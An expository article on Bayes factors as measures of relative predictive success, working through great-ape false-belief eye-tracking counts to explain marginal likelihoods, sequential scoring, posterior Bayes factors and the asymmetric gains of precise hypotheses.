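# Bayes factors as measures of relative predictive success, and how they combine

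## Bayes' rule, competing hypotheses and the data used as an example

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted a set of data. It is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis, as calculated before anyone had seen them, divided by their probability under the second. If the data were three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, the Bayes factor is 3.

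Researchers use Bayes factors mostly to test hypotheses, for which significance tests and their p-values have long been the usual method in most sciences. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so it can count against "no effect" but never in its favour. A Bayes factor can do either, which Kass and Raftery (1995) present as one of its advantages in *Bayes Factors*, their influential introduction to the method. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, list applications in astrophysics, forensics, psychology, economics and ecology.

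### Where apes look first

An experiment on great apes makes a convenient example because its results can be summarized in a few counts. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, asked whether apes can foresee what a person will do when that person is wrong about the facts. Apes had failed earlier tests of this ability that required a choice about food, so the researchers borrowed a method from work with human infants that requires no choice. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films and tracked their eyes.

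The apes watched films of a conflict between a man and King Kong, a person in an ape suit. In experiment 1 King Kong hides in one of two haystacks; in experiment 2 he steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes. Two opening films show that what the man is looking for can be on either side, and that he goes to the right place when he knows where it is. In the test film he sees where it is hidden, but it leaves the scene while he is away, so he returns with a false belief. For 4.5 seconds he approaches the two hiding places or reaches between them, giving no clue with his eyes or his walk, and the film ends before he picks one. The researchers scored each ape's first look during those seconds. The *target* is the place where the man wrongly believes the hidden thing to be, and the *distractor* is the other place. A first look at the target counts as anticipating his mistake.

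| | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Target first | Distractor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Experiment 2 | 30 | 22 | 17 | 5 |

Krupenye and colleagues reported p-values of 0.098 for experiment 1 and 0.016 for experiment 2. Twenty-nine of the 30 apes in experiment 2 had already taken part in experiment 1, so the two rows come from nearly the same animals.

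The counts record where the apes looked but not why. An ape with no notion of belief could look at the target by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues concede this, though they argue that such a rule fits badly with other findings on apes. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, finds their argument intuitive but would treat it as a working hypothesis until further studies test it. A Bayes factor computed from these counts, 20 of 30 and 17 of 22, cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict looks at the target.

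### Four hypotheses about one proportion

Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018) reanalysed these counts with Bayes factors in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*. They assume that each first look goes to the target with the same probability θ (theta), which is the proportion of apes in the population who would look there first. An unknown number like θ in a statistical model is called a *parameter*. For any given value of θ, probability theory gives the chance of every possible count, from 0 of 30 to 30 of 30. The *likelihood* of a value of θ is the chance of the observed count if θ has that value.

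To be compared using Bayes factors, a *hypothesis* must give a probability to every possible outcome of the study. "Apes look at the target more often than not" is too vague to do this. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) illustrate the problem with an unfair coin in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*. A claim such as θ > 0.5 covers many values of θ, and each implies different probabilities for the data. To get a single prediction from the claim, we have to give each value a weight. These weights form the hypothesis's *prior distribution*. The average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior, is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the hypothesis as a whole gave to the data.

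Four hypotheses about the apes differ only in the weights they put on θ:

- H0, the null hypothesis, puts all its weight on θ = 0.5. Each ape is equally likely to look either way.
- H1, the default hypothesis, spreads its weight evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1.
- Hr, the informed hypothesis, takes its weights from experiment 1. They follow a curve that statisticians write as Beta(21, 11).
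- H+, the one-sided hypothesis, is H1 without the lower half. It spreads its weight evenly over the values of θ above 0.5 and gives none to the rest.

A Beta(a, b) distribution gives each value of θ a weight proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The prior distribution of H1 is Beta(1, 1), which is flat. In experiment 1, 20 apes looked at the target and 10 at the distractor, so Bayes' rule adds 20 to a and 10 to b. The result is Beta(21, 11), the curve in Hr, with most of its weight between about 0.49 and 0.81. Ly and colleagues picture a sceptic who holds H0 and a proponent who has seen experiment 1 and holds Hr. Only experiment 2 can fairly test one hypothesis against the other, because the proponent has already used the data from experiment 1 to form Hr.

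Ly and colleagues chose the flat prior of H1 "for illustrative purposes". This prior makes a θ of 0.1 as likely as a θ of 0.7, which hardly anyone who works with apes would accept. H+ is not part of their analysis and instead follows the method Morey and colleagues use to test whether buttered toast tends to land butter side down. They take a prior distribution over all values of θ and keep only the part above 0.5.

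### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Write d for the data and P(H1 | d) for the probability of H1 given the data. There are two ways to express the probability that H1 is true and the data occur, and they must agree:

P(H1 | d) × P(d) = P(d | H1) × P(H1)

The same holds for H0:

P(H0 | d) × P(d) = P(d | H0) × P(H0)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(d), the overall probability of the data, which is usually the hardest term to pin down. What remains on the left is the posterior odds, P(H1 | d) / P(H0 | d). On the right, the Bayes factor, which is P(d | H1) / P(d | H0), multiplies the prior odds, P(H1) / P(H0). In short,

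posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Odds are a ratio of two probabilities. The prior odds compare the hypotheses before the data, the posterior odds compare them afterwards, and the Bayes factor is whatever the data multiply the one by to give the other. Since P(d) drops out, the rule holds for any pair of hypotheses, whether or not they are the only candidates. One needs the complete list only to turn odds back into probabilities.

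The subscripts on a Bayes factor follow the order of the fraction. BF10 has H1 on top and H0 underneath, so values above 1 favour H1. BF01 is the reciprocal, so a BF10 of 0.125 is a BF01 of 8. Likewise, BFr0 compares Hr with H0, BF+0 compares H+ with H0, and BFr1 compares Hr with H1. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who did most to develop the method, wrote K for what is now BF01, so a small K in his books is evidence against the null hypothesis.

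### Two things called "prior"

The prior distribution of θ is part of a hypothesis. It specifies how plausible each value of θ is under that hypothesis, so it helps determine the marginal likelihood and hence the Bayes factor. The prior probability P(H1) is the credibility of the whole hypothesis before the data, and it enters only through the prior odds. Two people who disagree about P(H1) will therefore compute the same BF10, as long as they agree on what H1 predicts. They will generally get different Bayes factors if they assign θ different prior distributions under H1, even when they find H1 equally credible.

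A genetics example that Etz and Wagenmakers recovered from a 1932 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane has both kinds of prior. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12. In that case the proportion of offspring that are "cross-overs", with a new combination of the two traits, will be exactly 0.5. With probability 1/12 the genes share a chromosome, and Haldane then treated all proportions from 0 to 0.5 as about equally likely. The fractions 11/12 and 1/12 are prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and the even spread from 0 to 0.5 is a prior distribution within the shared-chromosome hypothesis alone. Haldane then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings were cross-overs, and found that the probability of different chromosomes drops to 0.028. The odds on a shared chromosome go from 11 to 1 against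 to about 35 to 1 in favour, so the Bayes factor is roughly 35 × 11, or 385.

Haldane had solved a problem that goes back to the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1918 Broad assumed, as Laplace had, that every possible number of members with a given property in a population was equally likely beforehand. He showed that if m members of a population of n are examined and all have the property, the probability that every member has it is only (m + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 members examined out of 999, that probability is 10 per cent. Jeffreys later called this result "preposterous". In papers from 1919 to 1923, he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch argued that a general law, such as "every member has the property", must have its own prior probability, whatever the size of the population. Their 1921 paper also contains the odds form of Bayes' rule, which was new at the time.

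Wrinch and Jeffreys had the concept but no worked-out test. Haldane put a lump of probability on one exact value and spread the rest over the others, and H0 and H1 are related in the same way in the ape example. Etz and Wagenmakers think that his paper may have spurred Jeffreys on, though their evidence is circumstantial. Jeffreys published his first significance tests of this kind in 1935 and collected them in *Theory of Probability* in 1939. Alan Turing independently used ratios of likelihoods to break the Enigma codes during the Second World War and called such a ratio "the factor". His wartime assistant I. J. Good passed on the name "Bayes factor". Much of the later applied literature takes its definitions from Kass and Raftery.

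### Reading the number

A BF10 of 5 means that the data were five times as probable under H1 as under H0. H1 is then five times as probable as H0 only if the two were equally probable before the data were seen. If the prior odds of H1 to H0 were 1 to 10, a Bayes factor of 5 raises them to 1 to 2, so H0 is still twice as probable as H1.

On the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the difference between a Bayes factor and posterior odds with a breathalyser that detects every drunk driver but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of sober ones. A positive result is 1/0.05 = 20 times as probable if the driver is drunk as if the driver is sober. If only one driver in a thousand is drunk, the odds before the test are 999 to 1 in favour of sobriety. A positive result reduces them to about 50 to 1, so the probability that the driver is drunk is about 2 per cent.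 They also reanalysed a well-known experiment in which students seemed to guess the position of hidden pictures slightly better than chance, before a computer had chosen it. With one informed prior distribution, the Bayes factor for precognition was about 11, but they see no reason to conclude that precognition is now eleven times as plausible as its absence.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that a Bayes factor is the change in the odds, not the odds themselves, because misconceptions on this point persist. In *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research*, Tendeiro, Kiers and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 psychology articles for misuse of the Bayes factor and compared the problems they found to the long-standing misuse of p-values.

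Jeffreys proposed a set of grades for judging how large a Bayes factor is, and others have since revised them. The table applies four such scales to the same five numbers. The Jeffreys column follows the simplified version in Kass and Raftery, and the last two columns come from Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*.

| BF10 | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Current scale in psychology | Forensic science |
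|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | bare mention | bare mention | anecdotal | limited |
| 5 | substantial | positive | moderate | limited |
| 15 | strong | positive | strong | moderate |
| 50 | strong | strong | very strong | moderate |
| 200 | decisive | very strong | extreme | moderately strong |

None of these boundaries follows from Bayes' rule. Jeffreys spaced his evenly on a logarithmic scale, but in 1938 he described his choice of cut-offs as "definitely a matter of personal impression". Kass and Raftery call the categories a rough description of scientific standards, and they raised the threshold for "strong" from 10 to 20. Raftery (1996), in *Approximate Bayes factors*, prefers the revised scale because reasonable changes to the prior distribution seldom move a result across more than one of its boundaries, but often move it across two of Jeffreys's. Wagenmakers and Matzke suggest that the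 forensic thresholds are so much higher because a random person is unlikely to be the culprit and because courts dread convicting the innocent. These reasons concern the prior odds and the consequences of mistakes, which are not part of the evidence that a Bayes factor measures.

The labels still affect which evidence is accepted. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) deals with process tracing, a way of testing causal explanations of single cases. It treats evidence as sufficient only if the Bayes factor is at least 20 with equal weights and above 1 with the least favourable weights. A case with an equal-weights Bayes factor of 19 would fail, although it would shift anyone's odds almost as much as a case with 20.

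## How a hypothesis is scored on the data

In experiment 2, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the target, and the Bayes factor for H1 against H0 is 6.92. On the scale currently used in psychology, this is moderate evidence against the idea that apes look at random. According to Kass and Raftery, Jeffreys wanted to compare the predictions of two competing scientific theories, so the calculation starts by turning each hypothesis into a prediction.

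### From prior weights to a forecast

H0 is easy to score because it allows only one value, θ = 0.5. Any particular sequence of 22 looks then has probability 1/2^22, or 1 in 4,194,304. There are C(22,17) = 26,334 sequences with 17 looks at the target, so the probability of that count is 26,334/4,194,304 = 0.00628. The same calculation for every count from 0 to 22 gives the full forecast under H0. The probability peaks at 0.168 for 11 looks at the target and falls quickly on both sides.

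H1 allows every value of θ, and each value gives a different forecast. The most likely counts are 16 and 17 if θ is 0.75, and 5 and 6 if θ is 0.25. The forecast of H1 as a whole, called the *prior predictive distribution*, is the average of all these forecasts, weighted by the prior distribution. To see how the averaging works, suppose H1 is simplified so that θ can take only ten values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each with a tenth of the weight.

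| θ | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 17 in 22 | 0.0000 each | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0187 | 0.0913 | 0.1933 | 0.1262 | 0.0034 |

The entries add up to 0.4347, and a tenth of that is 0.0435. For the real H1, with its continuous spread of values, an integral replaces the sum:

∫ C(22,17) θ^17 (1−θ)^5 dθ = 1/23 = 0.0435

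Under H1, every other count also has probability 1/23. We can show this by drawing 23 numbers at random between 0 and 1. We call the first one θ and count each of the other 22 as a look at the target if it is smaller than θ. Each of the 22 then has probability θ of being a look at the target, as H1 requires. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among the 23, from smallest to largest, so the number of looks at the target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 22.

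A hypothesis's prior predictive distribution gives a probability for each of the 23 possible outcomes, and a statistician can write it down before the study begins. The marginal likelihood is the probability it gives for the outcome that occurred. For 17 of 22, that probability is 0.0435 under H1 and 0.00628 under H0, and their ratio, BF10, is 6.92.

Neither height means much by itself. The observed count had a probability of less than 5 per cent under H1, which is low, but its probability under H0 was lower still, at less than 1 per cent. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, illustrate the danger of considering only one probability with the trial of Sally Clark, who was convicted by an English jury in 1999 of murdering her two children and freed by an appeal court in 2003. According to an estimate that may have influenced the jury, the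 chance of two cot deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. Peter Green, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, objected that two murders may well be even more unlikely, and that only the comparison matters.

### Forecasting one look at a time

The marginal likelihood can also be calculated by forecasting one observation at a time instead of the whole experiment at once, which better explains why people speak of predictive *success*. The probability of two observations together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Under H1, Bayes' rule updates the weights on θ after the first ape's look, and the updated weights are used to forecast the second ape's look. Repeating this for each ape and multiplying the probabilities forecast for the observed looks gives the marginal likelihood.

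Under H1, which has a flat prior, the probability that the next look goes to the target after s looks at the target and f at the distractor is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Under H0 the probability is always 1/2, because H0 puts all its weight on that value and no observation can change this. Suppose the first two apes look at the target and the third looks at the distractor.

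| Look | Probability under H1 | Probability under H0 | BF10 so far | Log of BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: target | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: target | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 3: distractor | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.67 | −0.41 |

The product is 1/12 under H1 and 1/8 under H0, so BF10 is 0.67 and the three looks slightly favour H0. By the third look, the distribution of θ under H1 has shifted towards high values, so H1 gives a look at the distractor a probability of only 1/4. When that look goes to the distractor, BF10 falls by more than it rose on the second look.

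The last column uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. A forecaster's *logarithmic score* for an event is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The score is zero if they were certain of that outcome, and more negative the less probable they thought it was. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these scores over all the observations, and the log Bayes factor is the running difference between two such sums. Here the sums are −2.48 for H1 and −2.08 for H0.

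Forecasts can also be scored by squared error, as weather forecasters have long done. For a single yes-or-no event, this is the square of one minus the probability given to what happened. For the three looks above, the squared errors of H1 add up to 0.92. If the look at the distractor had come first, the probabilities would have been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the total 0.94. The total therefore depends on the order in which the apes came into the room, which is irrelevant to θ. The logarithmic score gives the same total both ways, because the probabilities multiply to 1/12 in either order.

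Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, considered continuous scores that fall as a model fits an observation worse. They proved that only the logarithm of the predictive probability gives a total that does not depend on how one orders or groups the observations. Their proof does not assume that any of the models is true. Hardly anyone believes that all apes share exactly the same θ, but a Bayes factor still has a clear meaning as a comparison of forecasts if they do not.

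Krupenye and colleagues tabulate counts without the order of testing, and the Bayes factor does not need it, because BF10 ends at 6.92 in any order. Only the intermediate values depend on the order. If the 17 apes that looked at the target had come first, BF10 would have climbed to about 7,280 and then dropped with each of the five looks at the distractor. If those five had come first, BF10 would have reached 5.3 after five apes, this time because the data would have suggested a low θ.

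Researchers also don't have to decide in advance how many observations to collect. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues illustrate this with the heights of candidates in the first 46 US presidential elections, a sample that no experimenter planned. Candidates who were taller relative to their closest rivals tended to win a larger share of the popular vote, with a correlation of 0.39. The p-value is 0.007, but it is calculated as if the number of elections had been fixed at 46 in advance. The Bayes factor, 6.33 in favour of a correlation, compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the elections that took place, and it can be updated after the next one.

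In the sequential reading, the forecast for the first observation depends entirely on the prior distribution, the second forecast can also use one observation, and after a few hundred observations the prior hardly matters. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, note that this is why the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the prior. Many statisticians therefore drop the first part of the sum and score only the later forecasts. Adding up the later scores one at a time can be very inaccurate, because each predictive density is usually estimated by averaging over random draws of the parameters, and for an outlier that average depends on a few draws. Gustafsson and Villani obtain the same total far more reliably by subtracting the log marginal likelihood of the early data from that of all the data.

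### Why the first look counts for nothing

The first row of the table has a Bayes factor of exactly 1. Under both H0 and H1, the first ape had an even chance of looking at the target, so the two hypotheses would have predicted its choice equally well whichever way it looked. In general, when two hypotheses have predicted some data equally well, those data cannot help to choose between them. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* (Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea back to Jeffreys and Wrinch, among others.

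In their example, two rival weather forecasters give the same probabilities for rain, cloud, partial cloud and sun on the first day, so the weather cannot show which of them is better. On the second day they disagree about cloud and sun, but both give partial cloud 40 per cent, and the day is partly cloudy. On the third day they agree only about rain, and it rains. The three days give no reason to prefer either forecaster, though different weather on the second or third day could have. The comparison depends only on the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened. This applies what the statistician Philip Dawid called the *prequential* principle, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

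For a single yes-or-no observation, the Bayes factor is 1 for any H1 whose prior distribution is symmetric around 0.5. The symmetry makes the average probabilities of "target" and "distractor" equal, so each is 1/2, the same as under H0. An asymmetric prior can give a different Bayes factor. H+, for example, has no weight below 0.5. Under H+ the first ape looks at the target with probability 0.75, so one look there gives a BF+0 of 1.5.

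Even when an observation does not help us choose between two hypotheses, we may learn a good deal from it about θ within one of them. Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues imagine a magician's coin that is either fair or has the same face on both sides, with two heads and two tails equally likely. One toss lands tails. Tails had probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so the toss is no evidence of trickery. But if the coin is a trick coin, it must have two tails, so the next toss will be informative. Heads would rule out the trick coin, and tails would favour it by a factor of 2.

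The apes are a milder example. After one look at the target, three quarters of the weight in H1 lies above 0.5. This describes only which way the apes lean if they lean at all. Reading it as evidence that they favour the target is a mistake, and researchers make the same mistake when they test a null hypothesis with an interval. Under a prior distribution that puts most of its weight close to 0 and 1, the 95 per cent interval after a single success runs from 0.66 to 1. The interval excludes 0.5, although the Bayes factor is still 1.

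This problem persists with more data. Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues constructed long sequences in which each new observation keeps the Bayes factor as close to 1 as possible, and proved that the p-value approaches zero as such a sequence grows. In their test of whether a mean is zero, with a standard normal prior for the mean, a significant p-value can occur alongside a Bayes factor of 1 with only 42 observations. The p-value reflects how surprising the data are under H0, but not that they are just as surprising under H1.

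### Strength of evidence as predictive accuracy

Textbooks mostly introduce Bayes' rule by presenting the posterior distribution as proportional to the likelihood times the prior, leaving out the marginal likelihood as a constant that the computer does not need. Rouder and Morey (2019), in *Teaching Bayes' Theorem*, think that students taught this way never develop a feeling for the marginal likelihood, and that they concentrate on the posterior instead of on how the data changed the prior. In their view, students also come to regard priors as subjective and likelihoods as objective, and so prefer flat priors. They add that students treat comparing hypotheses and estimating θ as separate subjects, because the marginal likelihood matters only for the first.

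Rouder and Morey's remedy is to rearrange the rule, writing Y for the data:

posterior weight of θ / prior weight of θ = P(Y | θ) / P(Y)

The data change the plausibility of a value of θ by a factor equal to how well that value predicted the data, divided by how well the hypothesis predicted them on average. The strength of the evidence for a value is therefore its relative predictive accuracy. In one example, a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, and the prior distribution slightly favours high values of θ. The density at θ = 0.75 rises from 1.62 to 3.24, so the data double the plausibility of that value, and its likelihood is also twice the average. At θ = 0.3, the factor is 0.07.

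The ape data show how closely estimation and testing are related. The outcome of experiment 2 had a probability of 0.00628 if θ = 0.5, against an average of 0.0435 under H1. Within H1, the data therefore cut the plausibility of θ = 0.5 to 0.144 of what it was. This is also the Bayes factor of H0 against H1, since 1/6.92 = 0.144. H0 is H1 with all the weight moved to θ = 0.5, so comparing the two amounts to asking how much the data changed the plausibility of that value under H1.

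P(Y) is the probability of the data before they are observed, though beginners often think it should be 1 because the data occurred. To address this, Rouder and Morey plot the predictions for every possible outcome before they mention the result. They then point out that the probability of the same data depends on what is assumed. The probability of 4 heads in 10 tosses is 0.205 if θ is 0.5, and 1/11, or 0.0909, under a hypothesis that makes all values of θ equally likely. For someone undecided between these hypotheses, it is the average of the two figures, weighted by the hypotheses' prior probabilities, which is 0.148 if the weights are equal. Only this average requires prior probabilities for hypotheses.

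We can then compare the hypotheses by reading the probability of the observed result from each graph. Two heads in ten tosses favour the general hypothesis by about 2 to 1 (0.0909 against 0.044), and five heads favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. The general hypothesis cannot do better at five heads because it spreads its probability across all eleven outcomes.

Rouder and Morey argue from their classroom experience and report no trial comparing the two ways of teaching. But the case for the rearranged rule does not rest only on how students respond to it, since it is the same theorem and leaves nothing out. The slogan "evidence is predictive accuracy" does not specify which predictions it refers to. *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026), following a remark by Carpenter, points out that Bayes factors measure how well a model predicts from its prior distribution, not how well it would predict after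 being fitted to the data.

### Why not average over the posterior?

The reliance on the prior has always bothered some statisticians. In 1991 Murray Aitkin proposed avoiding it with a *posterior Bayes factor*, which averages the likelihood over the posterior distribution instead of the prior. Agresti, Bartolucci and Mira (2022), in *Reflections on Murray Aitkin's contributions to nonparametric mixture models and Bayes factors*, point out that this is easy to compute, because most Bayesian software already produces random draws from the posterior and averaging the likelihood over them takes only a few more lines of code. An ordinary marginal likelihood needs more elaborate methods.

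In experiment 2, the posterior distribution under H1 is Beta(18, 6). The average likelihood over this posterior is 0.143, more than three times the average of 0.0435 over the prior. H0 has only one value of θ, so its likelihood is 0.00628 in both cases. The posterior Bayes factor is therefore 22.8, compared with an ordinary Bayes factor of 6.92.

The increase comes from using the data twice. The posterior weights are proportional to the prior weights times the likelihood, and the method then multiplies by the likelihood again. In the one-step-ahead reading, Beta(18, 6) gives the first ape a probability of 0.75 of looking at the target, because the weights already include that ape's look and the 21 that came after it. Picking the single best value of θ after seeing the data has the same fault in a stronger form. It gives 17 of 22 a probability of 0.199, almost 32 times the probability under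 H0.

Using the data to set a hypothesis's weights before scoring it helps a flexible hypothesis but does nothing for one with no adjustable parameter. The harm is therefore greatest when the simple hypothesis is right. If the 22 apes had split evenly, the ordinary Bayes factor would favour H0 by a factor of 3.9, and the posterior Bayes factor by only 1.4. An even split could not raise the posterior Bayes factor above 1.42 in an experiment of any size, because the data would already have shifted H1's weights close to 0.5 before the comparison.

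*Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past*, a Bayesian Spectacles post by Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, makes the same point with a general law such as "all ravens are black". If θ is the proportion of ravens that are black, the null hypothesis is θ = 1, and the alternative gives θ a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Each black raven has probability 1 under the law, while under the alternative successive black ravens have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/(n + 1) after n ravens. The ordinary Bayes factor for the law is therefore n + 1.

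| Black ravens seen | Ordinary Bayes factor for the law | Posterior Bayes factor for the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.99 |
| no limit | no limit | 2 |

After n black ravens, the posterior Bayes factor for the law is (2n + 1)/(n + 1), which is always below 2. Someone who starts out thinking the law as likely as not could therefore see any number of black ravens without raising its probability above two thirds. This is a new form of Broad's difficulty with general laws, although here the law has its own prior probability. Wagenmakers and Gronau call the result preposterous, the word Jeffreys used for the original.

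Aitkin rejected the charge. He argued that when one hypothesis is a special case of the other, the ordinary Bayes factor also uses the data twice, because it is itself an average over the posterior. It can indeed be written that way. If we divide the likelihood at θ = 0.5 by the likelihood at each other value of θ and average these ratios over Beta(18, 6), we get 0.144, exactly BF01. But the likelihood in the posterior weights cancels the likelihood in the denominator of each ratio. This leaves 0.00628/0.0435, which can be computed without a posterior distribution. *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference* (2010), a critique of Aitkin's later book, similarly argues that the posterior mean is only one interpretation of an integral that already exists. The posterior Bayes factor has no such cancellation, because the likelihood appears twice in its numerator.

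Aitkin also objected that the ordinary average describes a two-stage process, drawing θ from the prior and then drawing data given that θ, when the real data are already in hand. The description is accurate, but this process is what makes the average a forecast. His remaining objection is stronger, because a vague enough prior under H1 can push the ordinary Bayes factor as far towards H0 as one likes. This is a reason to specify H1's predictions carefully. Fitting H1 to the results before scoring it avoids the problem, but the score then no longer measures prediction.

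## Why a precise prediction gains more when it comes true

The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the possible outcomes of a study must add up to 1. H1 gives each of the 23 possible outcomes of experiment 2 a probability of 1/23, so a hypothesis that gives more than 1/23 to some outcomes must give less to others. Etz, Haaf and colleagues (2018) show in *Bayesian Inference and Testing Any Hypothesis You Can Specify* that this fixed total automatically penalizes models that spread their probability over many results. The fixed total also limits how much a precise hypothesis can gain, but it sets no comparable limit on how much it can lose.

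### Gains and losses of a precise hypothesis

In experiment 1, 20 of 30 apes, or two thirds, looked first at the target. Suppose a researcher therefore predicts experiment 2 from the hypothesis that θ is exactly 2/3. The probability of k first looks at the target is then C(22,k) × (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(22−k). Dividing this probability by 1/23 gives the Bayes factor for θ = 2/3 against H1.

| Looks at the target, out of 22 | Probability if θ = 2/3 | Bayes factor for θ = 2/3 against H1 |
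|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00015 | 1/286 |
| 9 | 0.0081 | 1/5.4 |
| 10 | 0.0211 | 1/2.1 |
| 11 | 0.0460 | 1.06 |
| 13 | 0.1299 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0.1781 | 4.1 |
| 17 | 0.1100 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 0.0611 | 1.4 |
| 19 | 0.0257 | 1/1.7 |
| 22 | 0.00013 | 1/325 |

The Bayes factor favours the precise hypothesis over H1 only if the count falls between 11 and 18. These are 8 of the 23 possible outcomes, but if θ is 2/3, the count falls among them 93 per cent of the time. The largest Bayes factor in favour of the precise hypothesis, 4.1, comes at 15 looks, the most probable count. The 17 looks that Krupenye and colleagues observed give 2.5. Six looks would count against θ = 2/3 by a factor of 286, and no looks at all by a factor of 1.4 billion. Twenty-two looks out of 22 would also count strongly against it, even though every ape would have looked where the researcher expected most of them to look. This is because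 a θ of 2/3 implies that about a third of them look elsewhere.

In this study, no hypothesis can have a Bayes factor over H1 greater than 23, because H1 gives every outcome a probability of 1/23 and no probability can exceed 1. Only a hypothesis that gave the observed count a probability of 1 would reach 23. Losses are unlimited, because a hypothesis can give the observed count a probability arbitrarily close to zero. More data widen the gap between possible gains and losses. With 220 apes instead of 22, the best result for θ = 2/3 would be a Bayes factor of about 13. If 60 of the 220 looked at the target, the same proportion as 6 in 22, the Bayes factor would be nearly 10^30 to 1 against θ = 2/3.

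The precise prediction, θ = 2/3, can gain more support against H0 than the vague one, H1. Fifteen looks out of 22 would be 4.4 times as probable under θ = 2/3 as under H0, but only 1.07 times as probable under H1 as under H0. For the 17 looks that occurred, these ratios are 17.5 and 6.92. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) quotes Jeffreys's general point that very accurate predictions are more likely to fail, but "in compensation they tell us much more if they are found right". Karl Popper and the psychologist Paul Meehl built views of scientific testing on the same intuition.

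A precise prediction gains more only where the hypotheses disagree. Etz and colleagues imagine a test of extrasensory perception in which someone guesses between two options 25 times. One hypothesis is that the guesser succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and the other is that the guesser succeeds 53 per cent of the time, just enough to cancel the casino's advantage at roulette. Each hypothesis gives θ a single value, which is as precise as possible, but they predict nearly the same results. Even the result that best separates them, no correct guesses, favours 50 per cent by a factor of only 4.7, and 15 correct guesses favour 53 per cent by a factor of only 1.3.

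### A broad hypothesis scores the average of its parts

H1 consists of two halves, H+ and its mirror image H−, which covers the values of θ below 0.5. The probability of 17 looks in 22 is 0.0865 under H+ and 0.0005 under H−. The marginal likelihood of H1 is the average of the two, 0.0435. When a hypothesis is divided into parts with weights w1, w2 and so on, its marginal likelihood is w1 times that of part 1, plus w2 times that of part 2, and so on. This weighted average lies between the smallest and largest marginal likelihoods of the parts, so a composite hypothesis never predicts the data better than its best part.

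The example of Etz and colleagues has the same structure. The probability of 15 correct guesses out of 25 is 0.0974 if the guesser has no ability. It is 0.0643 if all success rates above one half are equally likely, 0.0126 if all rates below one half are, and 0.0385, the average of those two, if all rates from 0 to 1 are. Although 60 per cent of the guesses were correct, the Bayes factor is 1.51 in favour of the null hypothesis even against the alternative with the right direction. That alternative puts much of its weight on success rates of 80 or 90 per cent, at which 15 correct guesses would be very unlikely.

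The Bayes factor for any hypothesis about θ against H0 is an average over single values of θ, so it cannot exceed the Bayes factor for the value that fits the data best, whatever the prior distribution. For 17 looks in 22, the best-fitting value is 17/22, or 0.773, and its Bayes factor against H0 is 31.8. To get the full 31.8, a researcher would have had to name 0.773 in advance. In experiment 1 the maximum is only 5.5, so no alternative could have turned 20 looks out of 30 into strong evidence against H0.

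*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) applies a bound of this kind to p-values. Suppose a measurement has normally distributed error and the result has a two-sided p-value of exactly 0.05. The best-fitting value of the unknown quantity then predicts the result 6.8 times as well as the null hypothesis does. Someone who began with even odds must still give the null hypothesis a probability of at least 12.8 per cent, although many readers take a p-value of 0.05 to mean that the null hypothesis is 5 per cent likely to be true.

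Averaging also limits a broad hypothesis's losses. In the simplified H1 with ten equally weighted values of θ, the average likelihood is at least a tenth of the best value's likelihood, so the Bayes factor for that value over this H1 can never exceed 10. On the ape data, the Bayes factor for θ = 0.75 over this H1 is 4.4. A hypothesis that puts all its weight on one value has no such limit when that value is wrong, which causes the asymmetry in the table of gains and losses.

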